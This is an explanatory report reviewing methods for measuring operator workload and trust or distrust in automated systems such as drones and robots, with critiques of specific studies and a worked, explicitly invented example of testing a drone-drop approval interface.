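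Hart and Staveland noted that each moment's experience gives way to the next, which can make it hard to rate a task afterwards. According to NASA's manual, operators' ratings after a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation correlated highly with their ratings during the task. But the operators watched a replay as they gave the later ratings, so the result is only weak evidence about ratings from unaided memory.

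Hart also warns that doing a very different task just beforehand can influence the ratings. Babaei and colleagues tested this by giving people an easy or a hard memory task before a typing task, and told them to rate only the typing. The mean scores for typing, 49.9 and 50.6, did not differ significantly.

### No universal limit

No NASA-TLX score marks the point at which an operator is overloaded. Hart called such a "redline" elusive in 2006 and thought researchers were still far from finding one that would hold across tasks.

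Several reviews have collected reference scores. In 2015, Rebecca Grier found scores from 6.2 to 88.5 across 237 papers, and in 2021, Morten Hertzum found an average of 42 across 556 papers. In two of Grier's samples, people who only waited still scored 12.0 and 14.8. Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* combined 87 studies and found a mean of 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians in real-life settings. The drone supervisor's raw score of 53 falls between those two means.

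Reference scores show how common a workload score is, but not whether the operator is about to make a mistake. To find the workload limit for a particular job, an experimenter has to increase the task load until performance drops and note the score at that point. The limit applies only to similar operators doing that job.

### Shortened and altered versions

Mansikka and Virtanen wanted to shorten the NASA-TLX for pilots. Physical demand hardly matters in a simulator that doesn't move, and its average rating was 14, compared with 41 to 55 for the other scales. The average of the other five scales had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the full raw score. Using only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration lowered the correlation to 0.83. Some of this agreement is automatic because the full score includes the same answers.

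The short versions rank missions in much the same order as the full version, but their scores are higher. Calculated from the published averages, the mean is about 43 with all six scales, 49 without physical demand and 52 with only three scales. Comparing the three-scale score with Hertzum's average of 42 would make these missions seem unusually demanding, when most of the gap comes from the omitted scales.

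Other changes make comparison with the reference scores impossible. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to rate mental demand, effort and frustration from 1 to 5. Their scores can be compared between the study's two conditions, but not with the reference scores. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found 14 that described altered scales. Twenty papers compared the scales separately without calculating an overall score.

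Hart doesn't object to adapting the questionnaire, but asks researchers to show that the new version works before they use it. The separate ratings can also be useful on their own. If a new display raises frustration but not mental demand, the designer knows better where to look for the fault.

### A difference in difficulty that the ratings missed

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether NASA-TLX could detect a harder task. They analysed data from 98 people recruited online, who typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up one after another, and participants pressed the bar when the right group was lit. Each group stayed lit for 1 second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one, and each participant used only one version.

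Participants needed an average of 5.6 steps per letter in the easy version and 11.8 in the hard one. Yet the mean raw score was 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.19). Babaei and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for such tasks.

The experiment is a weaker test than it seems. The steps in the hard version were half as long, so a letter took about 5.9 seconds instead of 5.6, and participants may not have felt they were doing much worse. They also used only one version, so they couldn't compare the two. Only 100 of the 188 people who started the experiment completed it, so some of those who struggled most may have dropped out.

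Even so, the result is a reason for caution about small experiments. Babaei and colleagues note that a typical CHI study has about 20 participants. If a study of that size finds no significant difference in NASA-TLX scores between two displays, the displays may still differ in workload.

### Asking one question during the task

A single question takes only a moment, so operators can answer it while they work. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment method, which air-traffic researchers developed, a prompt appears every few minutes and the operator rates their current workload from 1 to 5. In the 20-minute mission, a rating every 2 minutes would probably capture the peak in workload.

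Interrupting operators to ask for workload ratings can impair their performance. Tattersall and Foord found in 1996 that people did worse at a tracking task during periods when they had to give these ratings. Operators may also skip the prompt when they are busiest, so data are missing when the experimenter most needs them. However, a late or missing answer can be a sign of high workload.

Many experimenters ask a single question after the task instead. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, used a rating from 1 to 10 in their experiments on transparency. According to *Investigating the Task Load*, Hendy and colleagues suggested in 1993 that one overall rating may be enough. A single rating is quick and avoids the question of how to combine six scales, but it doesn't show whether the load came from time pressure, frustration or something else.

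Measuring workload over time can reveal effects that a single score would hide. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three studies, each with 40 participants doing several computer tasks at once. The studies combined NASA-TLX with a continuous workload graph, eye tracking, heart rate variability and a measure of brain activity. Workload stayed higher for a while after control of a task passed between the person and the automation, an increase that a questionnaire at the end of the session could not have linked to the handovers.

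### Response times in a second task

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main task leaves spare. The operator responds to simple signals while supervising the drones. The more capacity the supervision takes up, the more slowly they respond and the more signals they miss.

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard version for research on drivers, the detection-response task (ISO 17488). Every 3 to 5 seconds, a light comes on or a small device vibrates against the skin, and the participant presses a button attached to a finger. A response counts as a hit if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal. The experimenter reports the mean reaction time for hits and the share of signals that produced a hit.

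In a hypothetical example, an operator responds to a signal in 0.35 seconds on average with nothing else to do, 0.45 seconds while supervising two drones and 0.60 seconds while supervising four. If the hit rate also falls from 99% to 85%, four drones may be too many. The experimenter needs both the response time and the hit rate, because the mean response time leaves out missed signals.

The method measures workload every few seconds without relying on operators' own judgment of it. But it adds work, and some operators will neglect the drones to respond well to the signals, so the experimenter has to check that performance on the main task hasn't dropped. A vibration is usually a better signal than a light, because a slow response to a light can mean that the operator was looking elsewhere.

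A stream of artificial signals would be hard to justify on a real mission. Experimenters can sometimes instead use a minor task that is already part of the job, such as answering routine radio calls, and measure how long the operator takes to reply.

### Heart, skin, eyes and brain

Sensors can record continuously without requiring the operator to do anything extra. Each measures a bodily response that often accompanies mental work but also has other causes.

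Heart rate tends to rise with workload, and the intervals between heartbeats tend to become more even. A common measure of the second effect is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Suppose that four intervals last 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The differences between neighbours are 40, −50 and 40, so

RMSSD = √((40² + 50² + 40²) / 3) ≈ 44 milliseconds

If the intervals were 700, 710, 695 and 705 milliseconds, RMSSD would be only about 12 milliseconds. Real recordings last minutes, so they contain far more than four intervals. Exercise, talking and stress also affect the heart, which may explain why the swarm commander's workload estimates rose when visitors were watching.

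Skin conductance increases when people sweat slightly, so it is a sign of arousal more than of thinking. Pupils widen by a fraction of a millimetre with mental effort, but they react far more strongly to light, so a brighter display can cancel out the effect. Experimenters who use pupil size to compare two displays have to match the displays' brightness first.

Brain measurements track mental work more directly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves at the front of the head usually grow stronger and alpha waves further back grow weaker. EEG can follow changes within a second, but blinks and jaw movements disturb it. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which Rowan used, shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the brain carries. It tolerates movement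 better but lags several seconds behind the mental activity, too long to show which step of a 15-second decision was hardest.

### A robot experiment in which the measures agreed

In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) had 16 students work in pairs in a simulated nuclear power plant. One partner steered a drone and the other a ground robot. They had to find a radiation source, shut it off and bring a rescue dummy to safety. Each pair did this under three conditions: in the same room with a shared display, apart with a shared display, and in the same room with separate displays.

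| Measure | Same room, shared display | Apart, shared display | Same room, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Mission time (seconds) | 292.8 | 351.6 | 385.1 |
| Collisions per mission | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |

Separating the partners raised NASA-TLX scores by almost 20 points. Skin conductance, heart rate, heart rate variability and blink rate also changed significantly in the direction of higher workload. When the partners shared a room, giving them separate displays had no significant effect on any of these measures.

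Agreement between a questionnaire and four bodily signals is better evidence than any of them alone, because misreading a rating scale wouldn't change a participant's heart rate. Talking doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since pairs spoke the most with separate displays (299 words per mission, compared with 250 when they were apart), yet their heart rates were not significantly higher than with a shared display. Stress could explain it, because working apart may have made participants more anxious without taking up more of their mental capacity. Anxiety would raise frustration ratings, skin conductance and heart rate.

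The measures showed similar differences between conditions, but not between participants. Participants with more spatial or gaming skill had fewer peaks in skin conductance (r = −0.61), but skill did not significantly predict their NASA-TLX scores (r = −0.16). With 16 people, the true correlation for NASA-TLX could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4, so the sample may have been too small to detect a real link. Alternatively, skilled people may stay calmer but judge the difficulty against their own standards.

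Workload was also a poor guide to performance. Pairs took longest and understood the situation least with separate displays, although they reported much less workload than when they were apart. NASA-TLX and the sensors revealed little of this problem.

### Why measures often disagree

Workload measures often do not agree like this. Babaei and colleagues cite research by Matthews and others in which different workload measures each responded to changes in a task but did not rise and fall together. In the Army display experiment, a composite of ten measures differed between displays, while the pilots' own ratings did not. When Wright and colleagues doubled the traffic beside a robot, participants correctly identified fewer dangerous people, but their NASA-TLX scores barely changed.

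Workload ratings and performance can diverge partly because people adapt. An operator who falls behind can work harder, which raises effort but protects performance. They can also lower their standards or quietly drop a task, so that performance suffers but the work may not feel any harder. Hart points out that even a monitoring job with almost nothing to do can produce very high workload ratings, perhaps because staying alert when bored is tiring.

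Another reason is that the measures cover different things. Babaei and colleagues gave their participants a second questionnaire with 17 questions about specific mental resources, such as short-term memory and recognising faces. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with NASA-TLX scores. They take this as a sign that "workload" may be a label for whatever a particular scale measures rather than one quantity that all scales measure. The typing task may have exaggerated the disagreement, because many of the 17 questions had nothing to do with typing.

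If workload is not a single quantity, two measures of it can disagree without either being wrong. If an operator's reaction times in a secondary task get longer while their NASA-TLX score stays the same, they may have less spare capacity without feeling it, and would then be slow to notice the next alert. If the score rises but reaction times don't, the operator may be frustrated but still able to respond. The choice of measures depends on which of these problems the designer needs to find.

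### Relating workload to performance

High workload can be worth accepting if it produces better results. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, express the trade-off as a single number:

cognitive efficiency = standardised performance − standardised workload

Standardised values show how many standard deviations a result lies above or below the average. If a team performs 0.5 standard deviations better than average and a member's workload is 0.2 standard deviations above average, that member's efficiency is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

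Mullins and Fiore studied 28 US Army soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team completed ten simulated combat missions with crewed and robotic vehicles. In half the missions, software prompted the soldiers when switching tasks or changing tactics might help, and also let them reassign tasks. Mullins and Fiore measured performance by how quickly the team finished the mission. They measured workload with NASA-TLX, leaving out its performance scale so that performance would not appear on both sides of the formula.

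Efficiency was 0.54 standard deviations higher with the software (p < 0.001). One team's average rose from −0.27 to −0.07 and the other's from −0.70 to 0.00. The soldiers in the second team had known each other less well, and Mullins and Fiore suggest that the software made up for this. With only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the second team's larger gain.

Commanders benefited less than drivers and gunners. Mullins and Fiore attribute this to commanders having to evaluate the software's suggestions before passing them on, the same checking that slows an operator who receives advice. But there were only four commanders, so one or two unusual people could have produced the result.

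The evidence for the overall benefit is also weaker than one would expect from 28 people and ten missions, because everyone in a team shared the same mission time, leaving only 20 measurements of performance. The statistical model allowed for differences between soldiers but not between missions, even though a few easy missions with the software could have raised the scores of all 14 team members at once.

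Mullins and Fiore conclude that the software improved performance by more than it increased workload. But they report only the combined score, which would also rise if the missions took just as long but the soldiers found them easier. An operator with excellent results and very high workload (1 − 1 = 0) also gets the same efficiency score as one with poor results and very low workload (−1 + 1 = 0), though the first may need help before tiring and the second may need more to do.

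## Measuring trust and distrust

Researchers can't observe trust or workload directly. To measure trust, they ask operators about it, infer it from their behavior, or estimate it with a model. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2025) cites a review in which 89% of publications on trust in AI used questionnaires, but only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust. Researchers who want to show that distrust slows decisions therefore have few examples of how to measure it.

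### What the questionnaires ask

| Tool | When operators answer | Sample statements, in paraphrase | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire | Before use | I generally trust automated systems | Six ratings from 1 to 5, combined |
| Checklist for Trust between People and Automation | After a task | The system deceives people; I can depend on it | Twelve ratings from 1 to 7, as one score or two |
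| Trust of Automated Systems Test | After a task | I know the system's limits; it performs consistently | Nine ratings from 1 to 7, as separate averages for understanding and performance |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | Between or after tasks | I have confidence in the system | Three ratings from 1 to 7, averaged |
| Continuous Online Numerical Score | During a mission | I trust the recommendations at this moment | One rating from 1 to 5 |

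A propensity questionnaire measures what people expect of machines in general, not what they expect of the particular drone they are about to supervise. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), two groups of 270 people read descriptions of AI systems. Those with a higher propensity to trust machines mostly trusted the described system more, although the link was inconsistent for systems that performed badly. A general tendency to trust other people usually made no detectable difference.

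Wojton and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test in 2020. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as separating understanding of the system from the system's performance. An operator who knows exactly when a radar fails could rate their understanding high and the radar's performance low, which may indicate well-calibrated trust. The test has no statements about distrust.

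A useful questionnaire must also be sensitive, meaning its scores change when trust changes. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) covers this question for teams that include autonomous agents. According to the paper, surveys written for trust between people or in simple automation may miss what matters in such teams. Anyone using its results should also consult the corrigendum (2025) in the same volume.

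### How the 12-item checklist mixes trust and distrust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published their checklist for trust in automation in 2000, and it is still the most widely used questionnaire on the subject. Its first five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it works in an underhanded way, its intentions or outputs are suspicious, the operator is wary of it, and its actions will do harm. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity.

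In the original scoring, the experimenter reverses the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then combines all twelve ratings. Two operators can therefore get the same combined score even if their trust and distrust ratings differ.

| | New operator | Experienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven trust ratings | 2 | 5 |
| Average of the five distrust ratings | 2 | 6.2 |
| Distrust average after reversal | 6 | 1.8 |
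| Average of all twelve | 3.67 | 3.67 |

A new operator who has seen too little of a drone to trust or distrust it can get the same combined score for trust and distrust as an experienced one who trusts its navigation but has watched it misidentify targets. The two would probably check its target reports for different reasons and to different extents.

The distrust statements are mostly about deception and harm. An operator who expects a camera to fail in fog may not call it deceptive or underhanded, but still has a good reason to check it. An operator can therefore have a low distrust score and still expect errors.

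### Is distrust just low trust?

Jian and colleagues thought trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. They had asked people how closely various words related to each, and the two sets of ratings correlated at about −0.95. That is good evidence that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, but it doesn't show that one person can't both trust and distrust the same machine. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales add that the tests used single words while the finished checklist uses full statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested those statements.

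Later researchers used factor analysis to find groups of questions, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together. If distrust were simply low trust, all twelve questions should form one factor once the distrust ratings had been reversed. In 2008, Spain and colleagues instead found two related factors in the answers of 60 students who had monitored a system with an automated aid. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, with samples of 310 and 508 adults, also found that two factors fitted best.

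In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 completed checklists from 91 people in six US Army experiments. They also found two factors, which had a correlation of 0.56 with distrust reverse-scored (0.69 when they used one checklist per person). People who trusted the machine more tended to distrust it less, but the relationship was far from perfect. The statement about familiarity fitted poorly with the rest, perhaps because people can be very familiar with a machine they don't trust.

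Before the analysis, Wright and colleagues removed checklists in which several trust and distrust answers were the same, because they considered such answers contradictory. Some of these checklists presumably came from careless participants. But an operator who trusts a drone's navigation and distrusts its target recognition could honestly answer this way, so the exclusions may have removed some of the best evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

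In the largest test, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 US adults two short videos each, one of a trustworthy AI and one of an untrustworthy AI. One video featured a chatbot and the other an automated car. A two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, with a comparative fit index of 0.952 instead of 0.887 (0.95 or more is good). The root mean square error of approximation also improved, from 0.157 to 0.103, but was still above the target of 0.06.

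| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answered correctly | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot that answered wrongly | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car that drove safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car that seemed not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

In the average scores, trust and distrust look much more like a single dimension. Between the good and bad chatbots, trust fell by 2.57 points and distrust rose by 2.50. For the cars, trust fell by 2.04 and distrust rose by 2.05. A distrust score adds little to a trust score when a machine is simply good or bad. It should add more when a machine is good at one job and bad at another, but the videos did not show such a machine.

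The two factors could also be a product of the wording. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes answer negative statements differently regardless of content. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory still supports the distinction. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors, could not rule out the wording as the cause, and treated the answers as one score. Researchers could settle the matter by adding positively worded statements for distrust, such as "It is wise to double-check this system", and negatively worded ones for low trust, such as "I cannot count on this system".

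Wright and colleagues tried to show that separate trust and distrust scores are more informative than a combined score, in an experiment where 20 people helped an agent classify possible threats. When participants had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning, the combined score was significantly lower than when the agent filled them in. Neither separate score changed significantly, although trust came close (p < 0.06). They cite a significant interaction between condition and type of score. But they had not reversed the distrust ratings, so a fall in trust and a rise in distrust would produce an interaction even if the two were exact opposites. Their better evidence is that people's estimates of the agent's reliability correlated with trust in all four conditions and with distrust in only one.

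The idea that distrust is a separate attitude from trust is plausible but not settled. Researchers should still report the trust and distrust scores separately, since the same twelve answers provide both.

Newer scales differ in whether they measure distrust. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* introduced the Short Trust in Automation Scale, which keeps only the statements about confidence, reliability and trust. The scale distinguished better from worse AI assistants in two studies of about 180 people each, and it is quick enough to repeat often. But it has no distrust statements, so it can't be used to distinguish the new operator in the example from someone who has learned to be suspicious. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a scale for generative AI, developed with surveys in China and the United States, and groups people by their combinations of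 trust and distrust.

Scores from different scales may not be interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the checklist with a scale Chancey and colleagues adapted to fit Lee and See's theory, and found two distinct constructs.

### What a claim about distrust and delay needs

A finding that operators with low combined scores decide more slowly does not show that distrust slows decisions, because the slow operators may be new to the machine and still learning where everything is on the screen. A researcher would also need to show that the distrust score predicts decision time among operators with similar trust scores and experience.

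The timing of the questionnaire also matters. Most questionnaires come after the mission, when an operator who decided too late and lost a drone may blame the machine, in which case the delay caused the distrust. A rating taken before the mission avoids this problem, but it can still reflect something else, such as a cautious personality, unless the experimenter has deliberately changed what operators expect.

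A questionnaire's wording also has to match the claim it is used to support. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they borrow. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, asks whether an explanation is misleading or reliable. Someone may distrust a poor explanation and still trust the recommendation it accompanies, so a score for one doesn't measure the other.

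### Inferring trust from behaviour

Behavioural measures can be taken without interrupting operators, and they show what operators do rather than what they say. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five measures that an earlier Army review recommended. Each measured behaviour can have causes other than trust, and the last column of the table gives an example.

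| Measure | What the researcher records | Possible cause other than trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The operator follows a recommendation | There is no time to check it |
| Delegation | The operator hands over a task they could do by hand | The task needs constant attention |
| Intervention | The operator overrides the machine | The operator wants to practise |
| Reliance | The operator doesn't override it, even when it errs | The operator hasn't noticed the error |
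| Response time | How long the operator takes to act after a prompt | Another task is in the way |

If a study of delay treats slow responses as a sign of distrust, its finding that distrustful operators respond slowly is true by definition.

Suppose decision times are spread evenly between 10 and 20 seconds for reasons unrelated to trust. If a researcher labels the slower half "distrustful" and the faster half "trusting", the two groups average 17.5 and 12.5 seconds. "Distrust" then appears to lengthen decisions by 40%, more than the 30% claimed for air defence.

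A researcher who counts each check of the raw data as distrust, and then finds that distrust adds time, has only shown that checking takes time. To test whether distrust causes delay, the researcher has to measure or change distrust in some other way and keep response time as the outcome.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues tested whether questionnaires predict behaviour in trained operators. They recruited 17 US Army aviators, 16 of them men, who on average were 39 years old and had 2,188 flight hours. This study was separate from the Army experiment on displays and handovers, although Vogl and Atchley worked on both and used the same kind of simulation.

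The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each, with the same four tasks: system monitoring, communications, tracking and resource management. They could switch on an automated aid for any task at any time, and Ranes and colleagues counted doing so as delegation. If performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt suggested the aid, and following the prompt counted as compliance. The aids were 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

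The aviators filled in the six-item propensity questionnaire before the trials and the 12-item checklist after each one. Ranes and colleagues also recorded how long each aid was switched on. They call this reliance, but it covers more than leaving a machine alone when it raises no alert.

Aviators with a higher propensity to trust automation gave higher trust ratings after the trials (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted how long they used the aids (all p > 0.48), whether they switched one on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. The aviators used the 70% and 90% aids about equally.

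The type of task mattered much more. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues suggest that people prefer to hand over work that needs continuous attention. Aids also stayed on longer when aviators had chosen them than when they had followed a prompt.

Aviators' average workload rating was higher when they followed a prompt (20.8) than when they did not (15.9; p < 0.001, or p = 0.036 in a second analysis better suited to uneven data). As in the earlier experiments under time pressure, they may have complied because they needed the help. Using compliance to measure trust could therefore mistake the effect of a high workload for greater trust in the aid.

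Using the aids improved performance. The task score was 1.06 points higher for every additional 10% of the time that an aid was on (p < 0.001), but reported workload did not change detectably (p = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring the aids and so exchanged some manual work for supervision.

With only 17 people, a correlation between propensity and behaviour must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. The trust ratings came from more trials, but from the same 17 people. Ranes and colleagues do not compare the trust ratings for the two reliability levels, so it is unclear whether the aviators noticed the difference in reliability in five-minute trials.

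The study also used the checklist's total score, so it doesn't show whether distrust alone would have predicted behaviour. It did not analyse response time as a measure of trust. The results are a good reason not to assume that a distrustful pilot will use automation less, but they can't show whether that pilot would decide more slowly.

### Asking during the mission

Trust can change within minutes, and a questionnaire at the end may miss the change. Hartzler and colleagues developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score to track these changes as they happen. Operators rate their trust in the machine's recommendations from 1 to 5. In the first study, they used three keys to raise, keep or lower the rating, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each report.

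The 28 participants used four or eight drones to search for survivors of a simulated tornado. Eleven had served in the military, and five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. The quality of the recommended flight paths switched between good and poor every three minutes, without warning. Hartzler and colleagues interpreted accepting a recommendation without reading it as high trust, reading it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it without reading it as very low trust.

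Participants read 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before responding. They rejected 96 of the rest, accepted 23 and ignored the others. They accepted sets unread more often when their latest trust rating was high, and ratings and responses were significantly associated overall (p < 0.001).

The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. The test treats 749 responses as independent although they came from only 28 people, and 23 unread acceptances are very few to divide among five levels of trust. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was low enough that participants had time to read nearly everything, so whether they read a recommendation may have depended more on spare time than on trust. Participants also often ignored the prompts for ratings until a researcher reminded them, and such reminders would be difficult to give on a real mission.

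Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, measured trust in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions against air defences, supported by four uncrewed aircraft. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each radar track was a real target rather than a decoy. Participants could look up the individual sensor readings before deciding. They could rate their trust at any time, and the rating control blinked after 45 seconds.

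Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after participants learned whether a track had been real. The weighted score averaged 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in the others (p < 0.01). The score clearly responds to the machine's accuracy. The weighting probably strengthens this effect, because it favours ratings made just after participants found out whether the machine was right.

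The score also correlated with a trust questionnaire completed after each mission (r = 0.59). In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a study of automated driving, trust ratings during two drives correlated with a questionnaire at 0.73 and 0.64. A quick rating and a longer questionnaire therefore seem to measure much of the same attitude.

The continuous score had no significant relationship with how accurately participants identified tracks or how often they followed recommendations, but the questionnaire correlated significantly with both (0.41 and 0.48). In their discussion, Scielzo and Lin nevertheless describe both measures as related to performance. Accurate recommendations could also have raised trust, compliance and performance together, without trust affecting the other two. CAE USA, which employed both authors and whose staff had helped develop the score, funded the study.

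Neither study tested whether a low rating came before a slow decision. Since the ratings have time stamps, an experimenter could test this by comparing each decision time with the last rating before it. But a single scale from low to high trust can't distinguish distrust from lack of experience, so the experimenter would need a separate question about distrust.

### Estimating trust without asking

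Frequent ratings add work, so some researchers try to estimate trust from other data. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a model that updates trust from the machine's recent performance. In simplified form, it is

next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c

Performance is positive when the machine has recently done better than a benchmark based on its earlier results, and negative when it has done worse. The values of a, b and c can differ between the two cases. In an invented example, a is 1, c is 0, and b is 20 after poor performance but 10 after good performance. If trust starts at 60 and performance is −0.3, trust falls to 54. A performance of +0.3 then raises it only to 57.

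Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise simulated robots that searched for 30 survivors. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust, and the simulation paused if they had not reported for 45 seconds. The researchers fitted the model to data from the first full session and tested its predictions against the second.

People fell into three groups: about 59% gained and lost trust at similar rates, 33% lost it faster than they gained it, and 8% gained it faster than they lost it. Models for these groups had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone, but the last group contained only about four people. For the group that lost trust faster, the fitted value of b was negative, which would mean that better performance lowered trust. More likely, these people were judging the robots by something other than the rate at which the robots found survivors.

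This model uses the machine's performance, not the operator's behaviour, so it can't detect when a particular operator becomes suspicious for another reason. Other models use behaviour. In work from 2024 that Scielzo and Lin describe, Gibbs and colleagues combined ratings from the 2023 drone study with operators' gaze patterns to train a preliminary model that classifies trust. Scielzo and Lin also looked for a sign of trust in pilots' heart rates, which changed slightly around when the pilots learned the truth about a track, but learning that they had bombed a decoy could change their heart rates without changing their trust.

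An interface could use a model's estimates of distrust to offer more evidence when an operator seems doubtful. In research on delay, though, the choice of inputs matters, because a model that infers distrust from long looks at the raw data will produce estimates that predict slow decisions even if the operator was only having trouble reading the screen.

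## Designing and testing an operator interface

A good interface lets operators make the right decision in time, even when they are busy or the machine is wrong. Workload and trust scores can help explain why a display fails, but a display with good scores can still lead to late or wrong decisions. A test therefore has to measure the decisions themselves:

1. Work out from the task how long the operator has.
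2. List the operator's decisions and the information that each one needs.
3. Build at least two displays that present this information differently.
4. Recruit people like the real users and train them.
5. Vary the task load, the machine's reliability and the display.
6. Include correct advice, wrong advice and failures that set off no alarm.
7. Record decision time, accuracy, checking, workload and trust together.

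### The deadline and the displays

In an invented example, a drone carries medical supplies to people cut off by a flood. It picks a drop site, and an operator has to approve the drop. The drone reaches the release point 30 seconds after it starts sending the request. Sending the request takes 3 seconds, returning the answer takes 1 and opening the hatch takes 4, so the operator has 30 − 3 − 1 − 4 = 22 seconds to decide. If the operator doesn't approve the drop in that time, the drone flies past and has to come round again.

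The operator needs live video to see whether anyone is on the site, a map to confirm the location, and the wind speed to judge where the package will land. The designer should also list the ways the decision can go wrong. The operator could approve a drop onto a crowd, reject a safe drop, answer too late, or fail to cancel when someone walks onto the site.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends finding such problems with system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for hazards in how people and software interact as well as in parts that break. In one case in the guidebook, a team used this method to find 50 additional safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to its flight test procedures.

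Suppose the designer builds two displays. Display A shows the video, map and wind beside the drone's recommendation. Display B shows the recommendation with a safety score from 0 to 100, and the operator has to press a button to see the evidence.

If a display combines two new features, testers should also try each feature alone. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 participants monitored ground and aerial vehicles for hazards using visual information, touch cues or both. The touch-only condition isolates what the touch cues contribute.

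### Operators and test conditions

Students can help find confusing buttons in an early version, but the final test needs people with the same training as the real users. They also need to practice with the new display first, or the test will mostly measure how quickly they learn it.

Two displays, two levels of task load and two levels of reliability make eight combinations. Each operator can work at both levels of task load, with half starting at the lower one. But distrust of one machine can spread to another, so each operator should use only one display at one level of reliability. That requires four groups of 30, or 120 operators. If that many aren't available, the tester can keep reliability at the level expected in service and use two groups of 30.

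In the example, each of these 60 operators handles ten requests, and the drone's advice is wrong in one of them. Making half the advice wrong would produce more data on errors, but operators would soon learn to check everything. The wrong advice should come at an unpredictable point, and the video, map or wind reading should show the error, because otherwise no display could help operators catch it.

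Each operator also experiences one silent failure, in which the video freezes between requests without an alarm. This tests what happens when no error message appears. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends testing how systems handle faults such as lost connections and invalid inputs, including whether they show suitable error messages.

The computer records when each request appears and when the operator answers, and an eye tracker shows whether the operator looked at the video. Operators fill in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire straight after the session. They rate trust and distrust separately, both before and after the session, so the tester can tell distrust from inexperience.

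### The faster display loses

The table shows invented results for the two groups. For simplicity, the slowest tenth of decisions all take the same time, and the other nine tenths all take the same shorter time.

| Measure | Display A: evidence visible | Display B: score first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean decision time (seconds) | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Fastest nine tenths (seconds) | 13 | 9 |
| Slowest tenth (seconds) | 18 | 27 |
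| Late decisions | 0 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Correct advice approved in time | 262 of 270 | 249 of 270 |
| Wrong advice approved in time | 4 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Decisions in which the operator looked at the video | 276 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Frozen video noticed within 22 seconds | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 48 | 39 |
| Trust after the session (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Most users of Display B approve based on the score, and the few who open the evidence finish too late. A tester would miss both problems and choose Display B if they recorded only its shorter mean time, lower workload and higher trust.

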